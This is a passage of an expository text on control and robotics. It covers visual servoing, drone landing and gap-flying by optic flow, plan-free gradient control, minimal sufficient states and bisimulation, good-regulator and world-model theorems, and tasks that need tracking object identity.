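If v now stands for all six camera speeds together, the image coordinates change at a rate ṡ = Lv. The designer wants the error to shrink in proportion to its size, so that ṡ = −λ(s − s*) for some positive gain λ. The camera speeds that come closest to producing this are

v = −λL⁺(s − s*)

where L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which gives a best fit when no exact solution exists and the smallest movement when many do. Three points are enough to control all six speeds, but designers usually use at least four, because more than one camera position can give the same image of three points.

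Depth appears only in the first three columns, because rotating a camera moves near and far points alike in the image. The controller can still reach its goal with a wrong depth estimate. Suppose a point 2 metres away lies at x = 0.2, the goal is x = 0, and the camera can only slide sideways. With λ at 0.5 per second, the camera should move right at 0.5 × 2 × 0.2, or 0.2 metres per second. A controller that wrongly puts the depth at 3 metres commands 0.3 metres per second instead. The error still shrinks to zero, but at 75 per cent per second instead of 50, so the camera reaches the same position sooner.

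Designers can often use a single rough depth, such as the depth at the goal. But if the assumed depth is far too large, the camera may overshoot before the next image arrives. When the controller tracks several points and sets all six of the camera's speeds, errors in depth also bend the camera's path, and large errors can keep it from reaching the goal.

More surprisingly, the controller can fail even when the depth is exactly right. Suppose the camera faces four points at the corners of a square and needs to rotate by 180 degrees about its viewing axis. In the image, each point has to reach the opposite corner. The controller tries to move every point along a straight line, and all four lines run through the centre. The pattern therefore has to shrink, which requires the camera to move backwards. Rotating the camera moves each point at right angles to its line, so it doesn't help move the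 points along their lines.

With λ at 0.5 per second and the square 1 metre away, the camera starts moving backwards at 1 metre per second and keeps accelerating. The points would meet at the centre after 1.4 seconds, but the camera would have to be infinitely far away by then. A real robot reaches the limit of its arm's range or loses sight of the points first. Roboticists call this the Chaumette conundrum, after François Chaumette, who described it in 1998.

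One remedy is to describe each point by its distance from the image centre and its angle around that centre. The distances are then already correct and only the angles are wrong, so the camera only rotates. The image is the same in both cases, so success depends on which relations the designer builds from it.

The example also depends on labels for the four points. If the points look alike, a square turned through 180 degrees produces the same image as the goal, so there is an error only if the corners are labeled. Keeping the points distinct is one part of representing an object. Designers often provide the labels by attaching printed markers, and a tracker then has to preserve them from frame to frame.

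The method also needs the features to be in view. The hand of Wang and colleagues' robot may start outside the camera's view, so the robot uses a learned model of its arm to predict where the hand will go. It simulates a series of small movements in the model, carries them out and then uses vision to correct its reach close to the target. Average reaching error fell by 80 per cent in simulation and 38 per cent on a real humanoid robot.

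### Landing at a constant rate of expansion

A drone can land by holding constant the rate at which the image of the ground expands. This rate, the flow divergence D, is the speed of descent divided by the height h, which makes it the inverse of tau. If D stays constant, the height falls by the same fraction every second:

h = h₀e^(−Dt)

The table shows the descent of a drone that starts at 3 metres and holds D at 0.3 per second. The last column gives the change in divergence if the drone descends 0.1 metres per second too fast.

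| Height | Time | Speed of descent | Effect of 0.1 m/s on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0 s | 0.9 m/s | 0.03 per second |
| 1 m | 3.7 s | 0.3 m/s | 0.1 per second |
| 0.3 m | 7.7 s | 0.09 m/s | 0.33 per second |
| 0.1 m | 11.3 s | 0.03 m/s | 1 per second |

Without measuring its height or speed, the drone slows as it approaches the landing surface. In theory it never lands, so designers have it cut the motors and drop the last few centimetres.

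The landing tends to go wrong near the ground because the same small error in speed changes the divergence thirty times as much at 0.1 metres as at 3 metres (last column). A controller with a fixed gain therefore reacts thirty times as strongly.

Suppose the drone changes its vertical acceleration by 5 metres per second squared for each unit of error in D. At 3 metres, it corrects most of an error in about 0.6 seconds. At 0.3 metres, the same gain would correct it in 0.06 seconds. If the camera, computer and motors together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the drone is still correcting after the error has gone. It overshoots, then overshoots further the other way. For a gain K and a delay δ, growing oscillations begin at a height of roughly

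h = 2Kδ/π

which here is 0.64 metres. Lowering the gain far enough to prevent this down to 0.1 metres would make the drone take nearly 4 seconds to correct an error at the start, which is a third of the whole landing.

Guido de Croon, a roboticist at Delft University of Technology, used this fault to measure a drone's height. Optic flow gives only the ratio of speed to height, so a fast descent high up can look the same as a slow one lower down. But the height at which oscillation begins is proportional to the gain, so a drone that detects the start of an oscillation can calculate its height from its stored gain.

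Having to wobble to measure height is inconvenient. De Croon and colleagues later had a drone use the heights it obtained this way to learn how the ground looks from different distances. The drone could then choose a suitable gain from the appearance of the scene and land faster and more smoothly. This works only over surfaces that resemble those the drone learned from. The drone remembers a link between texture and distance, and it doesn't need to pick out any particular thing on the ground.

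### Drones that fly without a map

Cornelia Fermüller, Yiannis Aloimonos and their colleagues at the University of Maryland have applied the same thinking to drones too small to carry heavy sensors, in an approach they call minimal perception. A drone should extract only the information its task requires, and it can move in ways that make that information easier to extract.

GapFlyt, an early example, used one camera to fly a drone through a hole of unknown shape in a wall. If a drone slides sideways at 0.2 metres per second without turning, a wall 2 metres away moves across its view at 0.1 radians per second and the background 4 metres away at 0.05. This apparent motion, called optical flow, changes abruptly at the edge of the hole. The drone averages the flow over several frames to reduce noise, finds the edge, then tracks points on both sides of it while steering towards a safe point in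 the opening. It succeeded in 85 per cent of trials at 2.5 metres per second, with as little as 5 centimetres to spare.

The designers had already decided that there was a gap to fly through, that nothing in the scene moved, and that the scene had a near layer and a far one. They also assumed that the gap was big enough for the drone, since a small gap nearby can produce the same outline as a large one farther away. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal perception*, acknowledge that without distances in metres, the drone can't detect whether it has passed through.

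Sanket and colleagues also list the behaviours a drone needs, from avoiding obstacles to pursuit, and compare ways of achieving each. They rate switching between behaviours as easy for a drone with a three-dimensional model and hard for one without. Kirsh made the same objection to Brooks's robots.

Singh and colleagues describe a later system, Ajna, that uses even less information. A neural network estimates the optic flow and the uncertainty of each estimate, and the drone steers by the uncertainty alone. This works because flow is hardest to estimate where one surface passes behind another, so the uncertain regions trace the edges of surfaces. Fast-moving objects also stand out because they blur the image. The drone detected gaps in 91 per cent of 100 trials and dodged thrown or moving objects in 83 per cent of 60. The 91 per cent is a detection rate, so it isn't directly comparable with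 GapFlyt's rate of successful flights.

They also built a car 7 centimetres long with a colour camera and a depth sensor of only 8 by 8 pixels. A network trained on indoor scenes combines their outputs into a detailed depth image. The car steers by blending the direction of the centre of the largest safe region with a goal direction that its designers supplied. It completed an unfamiliar obstacle course without a collision in 90 per cent of 50 trials. The car estimates distances in metres, but its steering rule uses no map and does not divide the depth image into objects.

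According to Patil, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MinNav*, earlier systems that steered by uncertainty had to be told in advance what kind of scene to expect. MinNav handles stationary obstacles, gaps and moving obstacles in any order. It repeats a cycle:

1. The drone makes a small diagonal movement across its line of flight.
2. It finds the largest region of the image where the flow is slow, which should be far away, and moves sideways or up or down to line up with it.
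3. It turns to face the goal direction and flies forward for a set time.

When the drone flies straight, a point directly ahead stays still in the image whatever its distance, so an obstacle there can look like open space. The diagonal movement makes near points shift, including those in the middle of the image. Meanwhile, a separate process checks for a region where both flow and uncertainty are high in two successive frames. When it finds one, it interrupts the cycle and the drone dodges.

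Patil and colleagues tested MinNav in a netted space 11 metres long. Each course contained cardboard boxes, a gap with an average clearance of 17 centimetres, and a box or milk jug that swung towards the drone at up to 3 metres per second. The drone completed 56 of 80 runs, or 70 per cent. Most failures happened when it dodged into the side nets, which it could not see. It also took about 0.1 seconds to detect a moving obstacle, during which the jug could travel 30 centimetres, about its own length. Patil and colleagues accept that 70 per cent is not good enough for real-world use.

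They also ran 100 simulated courses with different kinds of input. Extra path length is relative to the drone with metric depth.

| Input | Success | Extra path length | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres | 100% | – | 10 ms |
| Relative depth, large network | 88% | 5% | 2,915 ms |
| Relative depth, small network | 38% | 17% | 100 ms |
| Optic flow, large network | 84% | 33% | 615 ms |
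| MinNav | 82% | 52% | 68 ms |
| MinNav without the diagonal movement | 57% | 58% | 68 ms |

The rise from 57 to 82 per cent is good evidence that a drone can make up for poor vision by moving in the right way. But a drone that could measure distance never failed and took a much shorter route, so flying on flow alone makes sense mainly when a depth sensor would be too heavy, too expensive or need too much computing power.

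MinNav has no internal state that represents the milk jug, and the drone would dodge anything that produced the same pattern. Its designers supplied the goal direction, the thresholds and the list of scenes to prepare for, which left out moving gaps and dead ends. To get out of a dead end, the drone would have to turn back, and probably also remember where it had been, or the same rule might lead it back in. Besides its camera, the drone used a laser altimeter, motion sensors and a downward-facing flow sensor to stay stable.

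### Several steps without a plan

All these robots do one thing at a time. Opening a drawer takes several steps in the right order, and engineers usually have the robot plan the sequence by predicting the result of each action. In *No Plan but Everything Under Control*, Mengers and Brock (2025) built a robot that chooses each movement from its current estimates, without looking ahead.

The robot continually estimates several quantities, including the position of its hand, the position of the drawer's handle and the direction in which the drawer slides. Mathematical links connect these estimates, and the strength of each link depends on the situation. For example, moving the hand moves the drawer only if the hand is holding the handle.

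The designers give the robot a goal but don't program the order of its steps. The goal is to minimise (q − 20 cm)², where q is how far the drawer is open. At each moment, the robot calculates how much a small change in each possible movement would reduce this quantity through each chain of links, and follows the chain with the steepest reduction. If the hand is holding the handle, the robot pulls. If it isn't, the gradient for pulling is zero because pulling wouldn't move the drawer, so the robot moves its hand towards the handle to make a grasp more likely. If the robot is unsure where the handle is, the steepest reduction comes from moving the camera to get a better view.

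The robot failed in only 3 of 70 trials with a real drawer. Some trials began with poor information about the drawer, and in others the experimenters moved the cabinet or pulled the drawer out of the robot's hand. All three failures came from mechanical problems that the system did not model, such as the arm colliding with itself. A planner that accounted for uncertainty worked well with poor information but had difficulty when the experimenters pulled the drawer away. A simpler planner with a precomputed path did badly in both situations.

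Mengers and Brock also tested their method on Blocks World, a classic test for planning programs in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, and block C is sitting on A. The gradient for stacking A is zero because A isn't free, but the gradient for freeing A leads to removing C. Once C is off, the gradient for stacking A is no longer zero. The method solved all 130 randomly generated problems, which had 10 to 30 blocks and sometimes needed at least 35 moves. It sometimes took more moves than necessary because it couldn't find shortcuts that required planning ahead.

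This is strong evidence that a robot can complete a long task without a plan, but not that it can do so without representing objects. The designers gave the system a separate variable for each relation between blocks and specified which quantities describe a drawer. The robot also keeps an estimate of where the handle is when the handle is out of view. It has a model of how its actions change the world, although it doesn't use the model to simulate a sequence of future states.

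The method works only if some immediate step always brings the goal closer. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player may have to take a small disc off the peg where it belongs before moving a larger one. Mengers and Brock say that tasks with such temporary setbacks still require planning. So do tasks with irreversible steps, because a robot that only follows the steepest gradient may destroy something it will need later.

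## How much an agent must keep track of for a given task

A drone that lands by flow divergence stores almost nothing, while the robot that opens drawers stores an estimate of the handle's position. Their designers chose what each would store. Roboticists and computer scientists have also tried to find the least an agent must store to do a given task. Other researchers have proved theorems that people often cite as evidence that any competent agent must contain a model of its world.

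### Merging histories

An agent's history is everything it has sensed and done so far. A sufficient state is a summary of that history that keeps everything needed to choose the best action for the task. Two histories can share a summary if the same action is best after both, and if this remains true whenever the same actions and observations follow both.

Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car on two occasions, once at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and once at 10 metres per second from 12.5 metres. Both approaches require a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, so a driver whose only task is to set the brake can treat them as the same. If a passenger asks how long the car will take to stop, the answers are 5 seconds and 2.5 seconds, and a driver who represents both approaches as the same state can't give both answers.

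Whether the driver can treat the two approaches as the same also depends on the view. While the road is visible, the driver can keep measuring the required deceleration and doesn't need to remember anything. But if the driver loses the view for a second while braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the car ends up moving at 17 metres per second with 31.5 metres left in the first approach, and at 7 metres per second with 4 metres left in the second. The second approach then requires much harder braking than the first.

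| Task | 20 m/s at 50 m | 10 m/s at 12.5 m | Can the driver merge them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the brake with the road in view | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Yes |
| Say how long the car will take to stop | 5 s | 2.5 s | No |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for a second without a view, then correct | 4.6 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² | No |

If the driver had been braking at exactly 4, the required deceleration would still be 4 on both occasions after the gap. If the brake setting is wrong, the driver has to remember a second number, such as tau, to get through a gap. The required deceleration D and tau together determine the speed, 2Dτ, and the distance, 2Dτ², but they contain no information about what the driver is approaching.

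An outfielder who blinks also needs to remember more than the ball's current angle.

### Minimal robot brains

Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, develop a general theory of how little a robot's "brain" can contain. They describe the robot as two coupled systems. The external system is the robot's body and its surroundings, which have a state x. The internal system has an information state ι, which it updates with each sensor reading y:

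ι′ = φ(ι, y), where y = h(x)

x′ = f(x, u), where u = π(ι′)

Here h is the sensor, π is the policy and u is the action. The functions φ and f give the next internal and external states.

An internal system that stores the whole history loses nothing, but it soon becomes impractical. A robot with two possible actions and two possible sensor readings has 524,288 possible histories by its tenth reading. The designer can shrink the system by giving each history a label and storing only the label. A labelling σ is sufficient if

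σ(s) = σ(t) implies σ(s′) = σ(t′)

where s′ and t′ are the states that follow s and t after the same action and reading. The robot can update its labels without consulting the full history if and only if the labelling is sufficient.

Suppose a robot has to turn round after three steps forward. To choose its next action, it only needs to know whether it has taken three steps yet. But it can't keep track of this by storing only "yes" or "not yet", because when the stored value is "not yet", the next step may or may not be the third. It has to count its steps, so it must store more than it needs to choose any single action.

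*The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a system as "minimal sufficient" for a set of tasks if removing anything from it makes the tasks unsolvable. Sakcak and colleagues prove that such a system exists under fairly general assumptions, and that it is sometimes unique.

Sakcak and colleagues cite work by Erdmann and Mason, who showed in 1988 that robots can complete certain manipulation tasks without any sensor readings. For example, a robot can tilt a tray to slide a loose part into the same corner wherever the part started, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the starting positions.

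These limits apply to fixed hardware and a fixed task. A robot brain that is minimal for setting the brake can't predict when the car will stop, and its designer would have to enlarge it to add that task.

### Bisimulation

The driver could merge the two approaches because the best action was the same in both. A designer who doesn't yet know the best action needs a stricter test. Computer scientists use one called bisimulation, which merges two states only if they have equal rewards and equivalent futures under every action. A reward is a number that scores what happens. In symbols, s and t belong together if

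R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

for every action a and every merged group of states C. R is the reward, and P is the probability that the action leads to some state in the group.

An agent can plan with the merged groups instead of the original states, because the best policy for the groups is also best for the states in them. An action taken in either of two bisimilar states earns the same expected reward and has the same probability of leading to each group. The states within each group are also bisimilar, so any sequence of actions earns the same expected reward at every step from both starting states.

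The two approaches to the stopped car are not bisimilar. If the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a second and then at 5, the car stops in time in the first approach but crashes in the second. Two approaches that differ only in the colour of the stopped car are bisimilar. Approaching a plastic bag is not bisimilar to approaching a boulder, because hitting them has different consequences. The agent must therefore keep track of whether a collision would matter, but it may not need any other information about what lies ahead.

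Exact bisimulation is hard to use with continuous quantities or noisy estimates, because even a tiny difference in reward stops two states from counting as equivalent. Researchers also use graded versions that measure how different two states are.

### Information bottlenecks

A designer may be willing to accept slightly worse performance if the agent can then use much less information. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, build this trade-off into the design of a controller. The controller acts on a small set of task-relevant variables x̃ instead of the full state x. In its simplest form, the design minimises

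expected cost + λ·I(x; x̃)

where I(x; x̃) is the mutual information between the state and the variables, which is the number of bits that the variables carry about the state. The constant λ sets the price of each bit.

Suppose a driver faces eight equally likely situations, made up of four approaches to a stopped car that is either red or blue. The two approaches above require a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The other two, at 20 metres per second from 100 metres and at 10 metres per second from 25 metres, require 2. It takes three bits to identify the situation, but one bit is enough to choose between the two brake settings. If λ is high enough, the best design uses no bits and always brakes at 4, so the driver never hits the car but stops far too early half the time.

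A sufficient state, by contrast, keeps whatever the best action depends on, however many bits that takes.

Pacelli and Majumdar report that their controllers are significantly more robust to unanticipated measurement errors. They support this with mathematical analysis and simulations, including one of a mass bouncing towards a goal on a springy leg. This makes sense, since an error in a measurement can't affect a controller that doesn't use it. But ignoring measurements also removes backups. A driver who has learned to use only the ground flow can't switch to another cue when snow covers the road. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) applies the same approach to learned policies.

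### Every good regulator

The theorem in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper is much narrower than the paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

A regulator in their sense observes the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. According to the theorem as given in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), any optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, the regulator is a simplified copy of the system, in which several states of the system may correspond to one response.

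This is a weak notion of a model. For a heater that is on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise, the model is just the rule that assigns "on" or "off" to each temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. The policy could even assign the same response to every state, and then the "model" would contain no information about the system. Entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a driver who always crashed would make the outcome as predictable as one who always stopped in time.

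The theorem also leaves out many good regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only those that are not "unnecessarily complex". They prove a version for all good regulators by changing what counts as a model.

In their version, an agent with internal state x regulates an environment with state y. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of pairs (x, y) that are all acceptable, and if the agent and environment never leave R once they are in it. An outside observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

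ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after the agent acts and gets a new sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

A driver who brakes at a constant 4 metres per second squared and keeps no other information will stop in time from any combination of speed and distance that requires that rate or less. An observer can therefore attribute to the driver the belief that this rate is enough. This belief covers both approaches to the stopped car without distinguishing between them.

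Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open without changing state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes either. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, who narrows down the suspects with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

Because the new theorem applies even to something as simple as a doorstop, it gives little reason to expect a rich model in any particular agent. The observer also chooses the set R, and different choices lead to different beliefs. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues don't see an obvious way to extend it to random ones.

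### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham set out a more demanding result in control engineering, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that must completely remove the effect of a disturbance.

Suppose a hill slows a car by 0.5 metres per second squared, and the cruise control adds 0.5 metres per second squared of acceleration for every metre per second the car is below its set speed. The car settles at 1 metre per second below the set speed, because the controller compensates for the hill only while the car is too slow.

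A better controller also adds up the error over time and accelerates in proportion to the total. The total grows until the error is zero, then stays at the value that offsets the hill. Once the error is zero, the stored total s satisfies ṡ = 0. The constant disturbance w satisfies the same equation, ẇ = 0, so the controller contains a copy of the rule that generates the disturbance.

A constant total isn't enough if the road rises and falls regularly. The disturbance w then satisfies ẅ = −ω²w, where ω depends on how often the rises come, and the controller needs an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

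In its classic form, the principle applies when the controller works from the error and must eliminate it completely, even if the car's properties change slightly. A controller that can tolerate a small error may not need the copy. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe the principle as a guide for a class of results that give sufficient conditions for a controller to contain a model of its environment. They show that an observer can interpret such a controller as performing a particular kind of Bayesian inference. As Virgo and colleagues note, the proof requires the controller to observe the controlled system fully.

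The principle requires something inside the controller to match the outside world, but only in its pattern of change. The stored total would be the same if a headwind or a dragging brake, rather than a hill, slowed the car by the same amount, so the controller has a model of a constant disturbance but not of a hill.

### World models from many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a result about agents that can pursue many different goals. In their theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume the following:

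- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and does not choose at random.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

A goal can require the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, next or eventually. A goal can also combine several steps in order or offer a choice between sequences.

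The agent's choices between alternatives reveal the probabilities. Suppose a car skids with probability 0.3 whenever it brakes on a patch of ice. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can sound the horn, then brake on the ice ten times and skid at most k times, or it can flash the lights, then brake on the ice ten times and skid more than k times. The agent has to commit to one option with its first action, so that action shows which result it is aiming for.

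At k = 2, the probability of skidding at most twice is 38 per cent, so a perfect agent flashes the lights. At k = 3, the corresponding probability is 65 per cent, so the agent switches to sounding the horn. The experimenter estimates the skid probability by subtracting one half from the value of k at which the agent switches, then dividing by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the experimenter can recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

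The error in each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. In the example, 100 attempts make a goal of 201 steps. The error is then at most 0.046 for a perfect agent, and at most 0.145 for one whose probability of success is only a tenth of the best possible. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned something about the environment if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

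The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.0032 under the same conditions, even for a perfect agent. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still be within the theorem's error bound.

Richens and colleagues also prove that myopic agents, which only pursue goals about the next state, do not need a world model. A myopic agent must know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants, but not how likely. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices therefore can't limit the value of any single transition probability.

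A controller that only stops behind the car ahead also falls outside the main theorem, even though braking takes several seconds. The proof relies on how an agent's choices change when its goal changes, and this controller has only one goal. Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations. The result is consistent with Brooks's robots, which had a few built-in skills, but it counts against extending his view to agents that can carry out a wide range of long tasks.

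A test of a simplified form of the procedure used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on the fewest steps to 0.034 for those trained on the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption.

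This is good evidence that the procedure is robust, but not that agents develop world models on their own, because the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model.

The theorem supports the word "contain" in the title only in the sense that a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses such a model for planning, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions just as well as an agent that reasoned about the ice.

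They add that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. An agent that only pursues new goals may not need to know which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is less than one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible options always achieves at least half the best possible success, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

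Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not choose at random. In the skidding example, an experimenter could offer a choice between skidding on the first attempt and avoiding a skid several times in a row. A perfect agent would choose three attempts without a skid (probability 0.343) over skidding on the first attempt (0.3), but would choose skidding on the first attempt over four attempts without a skid (0.240). Those two choices alone place the skid probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

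The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe the environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts. It needs knowledge of the environment only to choose the more likely option at the start.

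Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy. It can also fail if the goals refer only to the agent's observations. If every state looks the same, for example, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an experimenter can't recover them from the agent's choices.

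This exception matters for control by features and relations because a driver may achieve a goal about the world, "stop before the bumper", by pursuing a goal about something the driver can measure, "keep tau-dot at −0.5". Proofs about agents that pursue goals about the world don't automatically apply to such a driver.

### Why these results do not require objects

None of these theorems requires the agent to divide the world into objects. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the environment is just 20 numbered states, and a complete world model is a table of 2,000 probabilities. Renumbering the states would make no difference to the proof. Conant and Ashby's theorem, like Virgo and colleagues' version of it, is about the states of a system, and Francis and Wonham's principle is about disturbances.

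Two different boxes can be arranged on ten squares in 90 ways, with at most one box per square. Suppose one agent gives each arrangement its own number, while another stores the position of each box separately. If both agents choose the same actions for every goal, Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the same world model from both. A theorem that uses only the agent's policy therefore can't establish that the agent represents the boxes as separate things.

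*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent that never has to deal with the boxes may not need to track them.

Some tasks, however, require information about particular objects. If one of the boxes contains a key the agent will need later, a sufficient state must change when someone swaps the boxes. The agent can store this information as one of 90 numbered arrangements or as two separate positions. With five different boxes there are 30,240 arrangements, so separate positions may be much easier to learn and update.

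## Tasks that need identity and persistence

To find the box with the key, an agent needs more than a list of the features in view. An object representation also groups a thing's properties and links that thing to what the agent encountered earlier. Agents may need this when they act on something hidden, follow one of several identical things, match properties to the right object, or handle a new combination of properties. A controller that uses only present features can fail at all of these tasks, though fixing this often takes much less than a full object representation.

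### Something out of view

Suppose a driver sees a child walk behind a parked van. The street now looks the same as if the child had never been there. A controller that brakes based only on the current image has to treat the two cases alike, so it will slow down for every parked van or for none.

Storing the single fact that something is behind the van is enough to fix this. An occupancy grid can do so by keeping the region marked as filled. A driver who also remembers that the child was walking at 1.5 metres per second can expect the child to reach the far end of the 6-metre van after four seconds.

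It is harder to know when the danger has passed. If two children went behind the van and one has come out, the driver can keep a count of how many are still there, which is now one. The count doesn't represent either child in particular. But suppose one child went behind the van and an adult who was already there comes out. The count drops to zero while the child is still there. To avoid this mistake, the driver has to remember what went behind the van and compare it with what came out.

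Infants seem able to count hidden things before they can use differences in appearance to tell them apart. In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants two different toys that came out from behind a screen one at a time, on opposite sides, and went back behind it. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen was removed to reveal only one toy, as if they had expected two. Ten-month-olds did not, unless they had first seen both toys at once. At ten months, infants apparently rely more on where things have been than on what they look like.

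### One of several identical things

In a shell game, someone hides a coin under one of several identical cups and slides the cups around. The current image is the same whichever cup has the coin, so no rule that uses only that image can find it.

A player can succeed by remembering the right cup's position and, at each new look, choosing the cup nearest to it. Suppose two cups start 10 centimetres apart and each can move up to m centimetres between looks. The right cup will be at most m from its old position, and the other will be at least 10 − m from that position, so the nearest cup is certain to be the right one if m is less than 5. For cups moving at 1 metre per second, the player must look at least every 50 milliseconds. A player who also remembers the cup's velocity can manage longer gaps, as long as the cup doesn't change course.

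This takes very little memory, and none of it describes the cup. But sometimes no amount of memory is enough. If two identical balls roll towards each other at the same speed, meet and separate, the images can be the same whether the balls bounced or slipped past each other. To tell which ball is which, an observer has to assume something about how balls behave.

### Which colour goes with which shape

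A red square and a blue circle produce the features red, blue, square and circle, and so do a blue square and a red circle. A controller that receives only this list of features will respond to both scenes in the same way, however complicated its rule. Similarly, a driver who registers a car in the left lane, a car in the right lane and a flashing indicator, but not which car is indicating, can't respond differently to the two cases.

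One solution is to have a separate detector for each combination of features, but the number of detectors grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes require 100 detectors for combinations, compared with 20 for single features. Adding ten sizes and ten textures raises these totals to 10,000 and 40.

Another solution is to record where each feature is. If red and square are both on the left, they probably belong together. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people combine features this way by attending to one place at a time. In 1982 she and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people coloured letters while another task occupied their attention. Participants sometimes reported seeing a letter in the colour of one of its neighbours. This is good evidence that detecting features and working out what they belong to are separate steps.

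Binding features by place requires a map but no representation of objects. It works well while things stay in view, but fails when they move unobserved. An agent that has stored "red, left" and "square, left" will be wrong about both if the shapes change places behind a screen. To handle such cases, the agent needs a record of each shape that moves with it.

### New combinations

An agent with a detector for each of the 100 combinations of colour and shape has no learned response to a combination it has never encountered. Giving each feature its own weight instead lets an agent respond to all 100, but such an agent cannot implement some rules.

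Suppose a system has to take red squares and blue circles and leave red circles and blue squares. It adds one weight for a thing's colour and one for its shape, and takes the thing if the total is above a threshold. No set of weights can do this, because taking both red squares and blue circles requires the four weights to add up to more than twice the threshold, while leaving both red circles and blue squares requires the same four weights to add up to no more than twice the threshold.

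A temporary store that can hold any value lets an agent apply a rule such as "choose the one that matches what you just saw" to cases that have never occurred. More memory of past cases wouldn't help with these. Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that honeybees can learn this rule. The bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and had to choose the same colour inside. After training only on colours, they could also match striped patterns. The bee only has to hold one value and compare it with another, so handling new cases doesn't always require a representation of any particular object.

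Kirsh similarly argues that a controller that finds drink cans by a red streak and a shiny, circular surface will not transfer to coffee cups. A designer could store a grasp for every kind of object, but the right grasp also varies with hardness, smoothness and weight. With 20 shapes and five levels of each of those properties, this would already require 2,500 stored grasps. Kirsh thinks it more likely that people work out the centre of mass and suitable places to grip. These represent properties relevant to grasping, but he does not count them as concepts.

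### Where the present scene runs out

Kirsh accepts that an agent can go a long way by reacting to what it perceives. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A piece that fits now will not cause trouble later, so a player with a trained eye never needs to look ahead. He argues that this approach fails when a task depends on knowledge that the agent has to recall or work out. He lists five kinds of task:

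1. dealing with other agents, whose behaviour the agent has to predict;
2. responding to things beyond the range of the senses, including future dangers;
3. taking an objective view of a situation, as when following a recipe or taking advice;
4. solving problems, such as how much paper will wrap a parcel;
5. creative activities, such as conversation and music.

Most of these tasks require memory or prediction, but they don't all require the agent to keep track of particular things. Someone making tea for guests in another room needs to know only how many there are. Two of his other examples are more directly about identity.

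In one task, a creature has to retrace its steps. On the way back it sees each landmark from the opposite side, so a stored picture won't match, and it has to recognise the same object from front and back. Kirsh notes that many animals avoid the problem by using scent, and that people can leave markers, so this ability is needed only where such methods fail.

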